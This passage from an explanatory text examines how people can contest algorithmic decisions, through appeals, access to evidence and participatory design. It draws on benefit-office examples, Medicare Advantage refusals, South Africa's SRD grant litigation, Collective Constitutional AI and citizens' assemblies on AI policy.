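A model can also be accurate on average and still work badly for one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 flags concerned people with two employers, and only 16 of those were right. The model was then right on 40% of the flags for that group and on 304 of the other 360, or 84%. The office should keep following the flag for everyone else but stop following it for people with two employers, even though the model passed the audit as a whole. An auditor can find such a group only by thinking to look for it, or by having enough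 cases to search many possible groups.

An auditor can't decide any one claimant's case by dividing claimants into ever smaller groups. If 40% of flagged claimants with two employers are ineligible, the cleaner is probably eligible, but her neighbour with the same two employers and the same score may not be. The employer's letter would distinguish them where the auditor's figures can't. A mistake in the cleaner's case wouldn't contradict the audit either, because a standard of 75 correct flags in 100 allows 25 wrong ones.

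## Appeal: how one person gets a decision changed

A model can pass an audit and still be wrong about the cleaner. To get her rent money back, she has to appeal by showing her employer's letter to someone who can restore the payment. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and have it corrected.

### What has to go right

| Step | What the cleaner needs | How it can fail |
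|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that her payment has stopped and that a model flagged her claim | The letter goes to an old address |
| Reasons | "Your income in March was above the limit" | "You do not meet the criteria" |
| Evidence | The two wages on record, with the dates they arrived | The office tells her only that she scored 0.81 |
| New facts | A way to send in her employer's letter | The form accepts only what she sent with her claim |
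| Reviewer | Someone able and willing to reverse the decision | The reviewer runs the same model again |
| Remedy in time | Her money before the rent is due | She wins after losing her flat |
| Correction of the system | A change in how the model treats late wages | The model flags her again next time |

The cleaner gets her money in time only if the first six steps all work. The last step determines whether the same thing happens again. If each of the first six worked for 90% of wrongly refused claimants, independently of the others, only about 53% would get their money in time.

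The chance to add facts is especially important after an automated decision, because a reviewer with the same file may repeat the model's mistake. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports that people in Northern Ireland who appealed against benefit decisions in 2025–26 succeeded more often at oral hearings (58.2%). Claimants at a hearing can explain things that aren't in the papers, though people with stronger cases may also be more likely to ask for one.

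Delay can make winning an appeal much less useful. According to Benefits and Work, a British social security appeal now takes about eight months. Claimants lodged 45,000 appeals between January and March 2026, but tribunals dealt with only 28,000. Claimants won 60% of the cases that went to a hearing, but receiving the money does not restore a home lost during the wait.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

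The share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct is

share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If an office wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 800 mistakes and 9,200 stand.

| Share who appeal | Share who win | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 800 | 9,200 |
| 10% | 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
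| 50% | 40% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 100% | 2% | 200 | 9,800 |

An appeals process with a lower success rate can be a better safeguard if more people use it. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal and 40% of them win, appeals correct 20% of the wrongful refusals, compared with 8% if a tenth appeal and 80% of them win.

An office usually can't calculate either share, because it doesn't know whom it wrongly refused. It can publish the reversal rate, which is the share of all appeals that succeed, including appeals from people it was right to refuse. A reversal rate of 80% may mean that the original decisions were poor, or that only people with overwhelming evidence appeal, so it doesn't show that most mistakes get corrected.

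### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance, and they require advance approval for some kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports, from figures that insurers must give the government, that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of those refusals led to an appeal, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, or about 9%, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

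Nobody knows how many of those 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were mistakes. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals fixed about a third of all mistaken refusals if one in five of the unchallenged ones was wrong, and little more than a tenth if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones. KFF adds that a reversal need not mean the insurer was at fault, since the first request may have lacked a document. Centene, one of the largest insurers, reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed, but this is not very reassuring because it had also refused 12.3% of requests, compared with 7.7% for all insurers.

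These statistics cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm played a part. The best-known claims about the role of algorithms in refusals come from a 2023 lawsuit by patients' families against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the families allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the tool, says the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage.

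The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that a judge let two claims based on the insurance contract proceed and found that federal law blocked most of the others. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. UnitedHealthcare says that medical directors make its coverage decisions.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% figure is the share of challenged refusals that the insurer reversed. If both of the families' figures are right, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients appealed and 18 won, which is very weak evidence about the other 9,980. Even so, an insurer that loses 18 appeals and saves money on 9,980 refusals would have little financial reason to refuse fewer people.

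HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that account is right, staff had little freedom to depart from the tool's estimate, even if a doctor signed the final decision.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, hardly any appeals over the Social Relief of Distress grant succeed. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes it as the country's first large-scale, fully digital grant.

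Every month the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases and their bank records. May (2026) reports in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* that commercial banks verify applicants' incomes under contract. If more than R624 arrives in an account during the month, the system treats the account holder as having too much income.

Two legal practitioners writing in Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The system detects the deposits and refuses the grant. Other mistakes occur because the databases are often out of date and may, for example, still list someone as receiving student aid after it has ended.

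The person who collected the funeral money would get a short reason for the refusal. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Status Check Explained* lists "alternative income source identified" as one such message. She could appeal online within 90 days. But the application form had no place to upload an explanation of the deposits, and the regulations barred her from giving the tribunal any evidence she had not submitted to SASSA with her application.

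According to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, the tribunal examines SASSA's records, the bank checks and the income databases, and takes 60 to 90 days. Applicants must file a separate appeal for each month. By the time an applicant gets an answer about the first month, the system may have refused her three more times.

In 2024 the Department of Social Development said that about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded, The Citizen reported. The department also cited about 112,000 successful appeals in a year, though that figure may cover a different period. An official attributed the low success rate to better checks and said that "even appealing may not yield positive results". But a tribunal that sees only the records behind the refusal will usually reach the same answer, even when those records are wrong.

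The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court and won in the High Court in January 2025. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) struck down the bank and database checks and required SASSA to accept applications at its offices. It also limited "income" to money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the funeral collection. To fix the appeal, the judge deleted the word "not" from the rule that an applicant "may not submit" new evidence.

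The government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, and it argued that a wider one would deal with wrongful refusals. Twala replied that waiting for an appeal would still harm applicants, which is a strong answer when the grant is supposed to pay for this month's food.

The government appealed. At the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, its lawyers accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. They warned that having humans make the decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. One judge asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA's offices.

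The two organisations told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). The court reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development says it cannot finalise its planned policy on basic income support until the court rules (allAfrica, *South Africa*). *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (IEJ, 2026) reports that the Treasury is pushing SASSA to extend the same kinds of checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

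### Explanations and evidence

A claimant who wants to challenge a decision can be given three kinds of information.

| What the office provides | In the cleaner's case | How it helps her |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | "Your income in March was above the limit" | She can guess that the late wage caused the problem |
| A statement of what would have changed the result | "We would have kept paying if you had earned less" | She can plan for next time |
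| The evidence | Both wages with their dates, and a chance to test the model with one wage moved to February | She can show that the result depends on a mistake |

A statement of what would have changed the result is useful to someone whose record is accurate. But it could mislead the cleaner, because it treats her recorded income as correct and suggests that she should have earned less.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need "evidentiary rights", which would let them check the data behind a decision, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system. For testing, Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could then change details of their case up to 50 times and see how the score responded, without seeing the model's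 code.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old applicant, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria would not automatically get the interview. Testing lets her choose what to check, such as her graduation year, which an explanation from the employer might never have mentioned. The method could also work with a language model, which might respond differently to "anxiety" and "anxiety symptoms".

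Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a final result, people who had at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11. When people had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to their success. But lawyers may take only cases they can prove, and Stewart warns against concluding that access causes success. Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier when a case is strong.

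Evidence is not always enough. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access and still lost because US law shields platforms from that kind of liability. The person who collected money for a funeral would learn little from testing South Africa's system, because she already knows that the deposits caused the refusal. She needs a reviewer who will accept an explanation of what the deposits were for.

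### Who can use the information

Governments often publish information about their algorithms that is of little use to someone with a complaint. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by risk, which affects how staff handle them. The department has published an impact assessment and an outside review of the system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and finds three mismatches.

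The documents emphasised transparency, but applicants could not tell how officials had judged their cases, so they compared results and guessed at the criteria. Applicants' experiences also depended partly on where they came from, although the documents described a uniform procedure. Applicants suffered from long, uncertain waits, which the impact assessment did not adequately capture.

Applicants who post on Reddit may be unusually dissatisfied, and they cannot tell whether the sorting system, an officer or a backlog caused their problem. But not knowing what went wrong also prevents an applicant from telling a reviewer what to correct.

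In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose asking four questions about any rule: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. They distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that an affected person can invoke. In one document, for example, North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that the document creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone, its managers can object, but that person cannot use the document to demand notice.

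A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people when they used AI and to give them a way to appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal but dropped the notice. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved can still challenge the result, but is unlikely to ask for the algorithm's data. Gaikwad and colleagues examined rules specific to AI, but ordinary benefits law may give claimants other rights.

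### Cost, gaming and unequal take-up

South Africa's government has a point about workload. Its system covers about 15 million people and pays about 8.5 million of them. Spending ten minutes a month on each of the other 6.5 million would take more than a million hours each month. But the court did not order a human decision in every case. Letting applicants explain a deposit would take far less work, especially if software could sort the explanations and accept the straightforward ones.

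Another objection is that people who know how a system works will cheat it. Stewart replies that the limit of 50 tests would stop them from mapping it. That may be true of a model with hundreds of inputs, but not of a simple rule. If an office had a secret income limit somewhere between 0 and 1,000, someone could halve the range with each test and find the limit to within one unit in ten tests. An income limit should be public anyway. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, and a benefit office could do the same for its model.

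Letting people add evidence carries a different risk, since someone could forge an employer's letter. The office can check by calling the employer. Organisations can also cheat, by making a model behave better when it detects a test, so Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests.

Unequal use of appeals is harder to fix. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 80% of those who appeal win. If 30% of the first group appeal and 5% of the second, 760 mistakes stand in the first group and 960 in the second. The gap comes entirely from the difference in appeal rates. Some people cannot apply at all, so they have no decision to appeal and are not counted in the reversal rate. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* reports campaigners' estimate that South Africa's online-only application system shuts out about 14% of eligible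 people because they lack internet access.

### Review without an appeal

The office could address unequal take-up by reviewing refusals without waiting for an appeal. If a second reviewer checked every refusal and caught only half of the 10,000 mistakes, the office would correct 5,000 of them, compared with 800 if a tenth of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of those win. The office would also have to review all the correct refusals, so it might start with the kinds that are most often wrong.

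Automatic review has the same weakness as South Africa's tribunal if the reviewer sees only the original file. The office should therefore ask the claimant about the doubtful fact before it stops the payment. A message asking the cleaner why two wages arrived in March could make an appeal unnecessary. Some people will not reply, and the office should not treat their silence as proof that they are ineligible. Continuing payments during a review would cost money when the refusal was right, but it would protect eligible claimants from losing their homes while they wait.

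The office can also investigate a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If 60 out of 400 were wrong, it would know that about 15% of its unappealed refusals were mistakes. It couldn't learn this from the reversal rate, which covers only appealed decisions.

Successful appeals can help people who never appealed, if someone looks for the cause of the mistakes. Suppose that late wages caused half of the 10,000 mistakes, and that 400 of the 800 successful appeals involved late wages. If the office finds and reopens every case with a late wage, it can correct all 5,000 of those mistakes. Together with the other 400 successful appeals, this raises the total corrected from 800 to 5,400 without any more appeals. If the office doesn't reopen those cases, the mistake continues for everyone else, as it did under Robodebt.

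On appeal, the office corrects only cases where it misapplied its own rules. A claimant who thinks the income limit or the model's threshold is unfair will usually lose, because the office applied it correctly.

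## Participatory specification: who decides what the algorithm aims at

A claimant who wants to challenge the threshold itself needs a say before the office starts using the model, and participatory specification is meant to give her one.

### Value choices in a model

Whoever builds the benefit office's model has to make several choices that its records can't settle.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
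|---|---|---|
| Target | Any claim that investigators found ineligible | Only overpayments large enough to be worth recovering |
| Permitted data | Earnings records | Earnings records and bank transactions |
| Groups compared | Men and women | People with one employer and people with several |
| Threshold | Stop payment above 0.7 | Stop payment above 0.9 |

A bad target can do great harm, as it did when a hospital model predicted costs instead of illness. Bank transactions might make a model more accurate, but a claimant could still object to officials seeing what she buys. An auditor who compares only men with women won't notice that the model is usually wrong about people with two jobs.

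Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) observe in *WeBuildAI* that people who agree on a principle tend to disagree about the objectives, measures and thresholds for putting it into practice. For example, everyone in the benefit office may want to be fair to claimants and taxpayers but disagree about whether the threshold should be 0.7.

### The threshold rule

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to analyse because simple algebra connects it to a value judgement. Let p be the probability that a claim is ineligible, C_FP the cost of a false positive (wrongly stopping a payment) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (wrongly paying a claim). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

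Stopping the payment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Continuing to pay is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The office should stop the payment when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly paying a claim are equally bad, the office should stop payment when the probability that the claim is invalid exceeds 50%. If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 90%. An office that uses a 70% threshold is therefore treating a wrongly stopped payment as about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongly paid claim, even if nobody there has discussed the ratio.

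Accuracy figures cannot settle how heavily to weigh a wrongly stopped payment against a wrongly paid claim. Suppose 40 of the 100 claims flagged each week score above 0.9, and 37 of those 40 are ineligible. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut wrongly stopped payments from 20 to 3 but increase wrongly paid claims from 40 to 83, so the model would be right about 914 claims in 1,000 instead of 940. If the two errors are equally bad, the office does less harm at 0.7 (60 units against 86). If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad, the office does half as much harm at 0.9 (110 units against 220), despite the lower accuracy.

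Engineers have no special knowledge of how bad it is to lose a month's rent money. Claimants know much more about that, though they don't bear most of the cost of wrong payments. A claimant can also reasonably reject the minister's ratio without being able to prove that her own is right, and Estlund thinks a government has to answer that kind of objection.

### Models that vote for people

The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might mean longer drives for volunteers. Over a year, Lee and colleagues helped 23 participants design an algorithm to make this trade-off. The participants were donors, volunteers, and staff from the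 recipient organisations and the nonprofit.

The researchers took the algorithm's factors, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, from earlier interviews. Each participant then chose between two invented recipients in each of 40 to 50 pairs, and the researchers fitted a model to those choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the fitted models. Ten of them thought the fitted model represented their views better.

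For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings by giving the last recipient on each list no points, the one above it one point, and so on. The recipient with the most points ranks first. All but one participant wanted groups to have unequal influence, and on average they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A human dispatcher would see the top twelve recipients and make the final choice.

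The researchers tried the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipient organisations that got the least food would have received about 20% of donations instead of about 5%, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These results don't show that participation caused the improvements, because choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, and staff might have designed an equally good algorithm by themselves. But one employee had assumed that volunteers cared more about short drives than they did, so staff would have started from a mistake.

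The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee favoured poorer areas when she wrote scoring rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between paired options, because they reminded her of real deliveries. Neither answer is obviously her true view, so whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already used a similar method on a far larger scale. They took 18 million choices, made by 1.3 million people on a website, about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They proposed fitting a model to each voter, merging the models into one summary, and using the summary to predict how everyone would rank the options in a new dilemma. A voting rule would then pick the winner. They tested this on the website's data, not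 in cars.

Language models have since allowed people's stand-ins to argue as well as vote. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents start from their users' views and deliberate on their behalf. A claimant with two jobs could take part without giving up her weekends. But she would be deferring to the agent about her own opinions and would need to check occasionally that it still represented them.

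### A public constitution for a chatbot

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a language model to prefer answers that fit them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project got the principles from 1,002 American adults instead.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They then sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement with it. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-scoring statement they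 kept had a score of 0.723.

Multiplying the shares of each group that agree with a statement makes it hard for one group to outvote the other. If 86% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.74 and is included. If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.49 and is excluded, although about 81% of all participants support it.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. The researchers did not directly measure whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how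 closely models trained this way follow each principle.

The researchers also made some of the decisions themselves. They deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so deleting it today would settle a disputed question without a vote.

### Residents chosen by lottery

Some newer projects bring people together in person. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a foundation lets residents chosen by lottery distribute money for local culture, and in 2025 they also set the weights in the algorithm that divided it. Yang and Scheurer (2025) report in *Komitee Equal Shares* that the 38 members agreed on eight aims and weighted them from 19% for curiosity and learning to 6% for tradition and history. They also voted on how much of the budget should depend on these aims and how much on individual votes. Their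 answers ranged from 20% to 80%, with an average close to half, so they split the budget equally between the two.

The algorithm gave every member and every aim a share of the budget, and funded a project only if its supporters' shares could together cover the cost. It spent CHF 378,901 on 43 of 121 proposals. If the committee had counted only individual votes and funded the most popular projects until the money ran out, it would have paid for 35. Members also got a receipt showing which projects their share had funded.

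In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a citizens' assembly how the county government should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), 29 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They wanted humans to make all final decisions and a new oversight board to classify systems by risk.

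One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. Either limit would require the county to define "error rate". The benefit office's model is wrong about 6% of all claims but 20% of the claims it flags, so whether it meets a 15% limit depends on which rate the county uses. If officials choose the measure later, residents can get a policy they didn't intend, even if the limit they chose was sensible.

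### Being consulted and holding power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, ranked kinds of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs by how much power citizens have. She grouped the rungs into three levels.

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | The office invites claimants to a meeting to persuade them that the model is fair |
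| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Claimants comment on the threshold, and the minister decides |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | The minister cannot lower the threshold unless a panel of claimants agrees |

The Winterthur committee is fairly high on the ladder because its decisions allocated actual money, although the money belonged to a private foundation that could end the arrangement. Participants in the constitution experiment were closer to being consulted, since they could not make Anthropic use the result in a product.

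The Snohomish assembly was also advisory. *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (HeraldNet, 2026) said that the county council was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. In July, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognised the assembly's work, which is not the same as adopting its proposals. Ireland has a more formal procedure. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, which may still reject them.

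Oakland, California, places a firmer legal duty on its officials. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, explain that the city council can approve a surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission has no veto, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

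One democratic objection to letting a panel overrule elected officials is that voters can't remove its members. But a parliament could pass a law giving a panel control over one defined choice, such as the ratio between the two errors, and could change that law later. The minister would then run the model within a limit that the minister could not change alone.

### Who takes part

Participants often differ from the people whom the algorithm affects. In the food project, everyone was white except one Asian participant, and the people who ate the food were represented only by staff who served them. The researchers said that those who ate the food knew little about how donations reached them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. The constitution experiment screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes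 how a project on a Dutch welfare algorithm brought in municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. An ombudsman may know more about common faults than any one claimant, but the ombudsman's own benefits aren't at stake.

Choosing people by lottery helps, especially if the organisers pay them. Snohomish County's assembly members got $500 each and childcare. Still, in Winterthur only 42 of the 250 people picked by lottery agreed to serve, and more than 60% of the final committee had a university-level education.

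A representative panel could still leave out the people it most needs to hear from. If 2% of residents claim housing support while working for two employers, a random panel of 29 has a 56% chance of including none of them. The office would need to reserve seats for them if it wanted to hear about late wages. But it shouldn't let them set the error ratio alone, because they would benefit from a high threshold while other people bore the consequences. How many seats each group gets is another value choice, and in the food project the participants gave the largest share to the organisation already in charge.

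### How votes are combined

The same opinions can produce different policies under different voting rules. Suppose nine panel members rank three thresholds for stopping a payment.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 50% |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the threshold is 50%. If the panel drops the option with the fewest first choices and votes again, 90% beats 50% by five votes to four. Under the Borda rule, 75% wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others.

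Averaging has the same problem. Suppose one person thinks a wrongly stopped payment is as bad as a wrongly paid claim, and another thinks it is nine times as bad. Averaging their ratios gives five, which implies a threshold of 83%, but averaging their individual thresholds of 50% and 90% gives 70%.

Noothigattu and colleagues can reply with their proof that, for the kinds of summary model they used, all the common voting rules accept the same winner, the option with the highest typical value in the summary. The theorem is correct, but it applies after the researchers have merged the voters into one model. That model treats people's rankings as random variations on a single shared view, so it removes the disagreement between distinct camps, like those in the panel above, before the vote.

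A better reply is that every method of collective decision, including elections, has this problem. The panel can agree on a voting rule before anyone knows which option it favours, and the office can also publish the results under other rules. If all of these rules give the same threshold, choosing one over another did not affect it.

### Majorities and minorities

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everybody. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring agreement across groups, but their method protects only the groups that their software finds. If a minority made up 5% of each opinion group, its members could unanimously reject a statement, and the statement would still score 0.90 if everyone else agreed with it.

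Winterthur's method protects smaller groups differently, by giving each person control of an equal share of the budget. Suppose six of ten people like one set of projects and four like another. If the most popular projects win, the six may spend the whole budget, but with equal shares the four control 40% of it. This works because money can be divided among people, while a threshold that applies to every claimant can't be.

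Requiring a large majority, as Snohomish County did with its 80% rule, protects minorities from new rules but not from existing ones. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted. The rule let about a fifth of the assembly block a safeguard for workers, although the final report listed it as having broad support. For the benefit office, it would be safer to put some protections, such as the right to appeal, outside the panel's control and let it vote on the rest.

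### Participation as cover

An agency may also consult people after it has already decided. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about public systems in three places in the United States, and argue that agencies record the comments that fit their categories and lose the ones that would restrict what the agencies can do.

Allegheny County called community engagement a priority for its child neglect model and counted six meetings about the project. The outside participants named in its evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups and a judge, but the documents don't show that any affected families took part or that anyone considered whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child. Families may have said things that nobody wrote down, but later officials are unlikely to act on an objection that isn't in the file.

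Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it for years, and in 2020 the council heard them and voted to keep the technology. The activist Tawana Petty told the council that a racially biased technology was being used on Black residents while mostly white cities banned it. One councilmember justified his vote by saying crime victims wanted every available tool. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the police deployed new surveillance technology, but it exempted emergencies and let the police define them.

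A council can listen carefully and still disagree, so losing a vote doesn't prove that a consultation was a sham. But the councilmember's reason didn't answer Petty's point about race. A fairer test is whether anything people said could have changed the decision. If the benefit office has already signed a three-year contract for a model that uses bank records, it can still change the threshold but perhaps not the data. It should tell participants this before they give up a weekend, and tell them afterwards what it changed and why. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without results may tire people of taking part.

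### Refusing the system

Some people object to using a model at all, so a better threshold would not satisfy them. A member of the Snohomish assembly told KNKX that she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but had come to understand that this was "completely not an option". Amsterdam went ahead with its Smart Check pilot although a council representing welfare recipients had objected. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. An office that counts only the comments it receives will miss this and mistake a boycott for lack of interest.

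The office could let claimants refuse the model and have a caseworker assess their claims without it. If a tenth of claimants asked for this, it would add about as much work as a careful review of every claim the model flags. Caseworkers would have to not treat the request as a sign of fraud, or refusing would become another way to get flagged. Individual refusal also leaves the model in place for everyone who doesn't know they can opt out.

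Refusing the model for everyone is harder to justify as an absolute right of claimants, because other people pay for the benefits and may wait longer for a decision if staff have to do more by hand. Their interests should count too, but refusal should still be an option. The office could explain what it would do under each option, then ask a panel to choose between several thresholds and no model at all. Without the model, for example, caseworkers might check 100 claims at random each week, which would find at most about 12 ineligible claims instead of 80. A panel might still prefer random checks because every claimant would face the same chance of being checked, and the model's better record wouldn't show that the panel had chosen wrongly.
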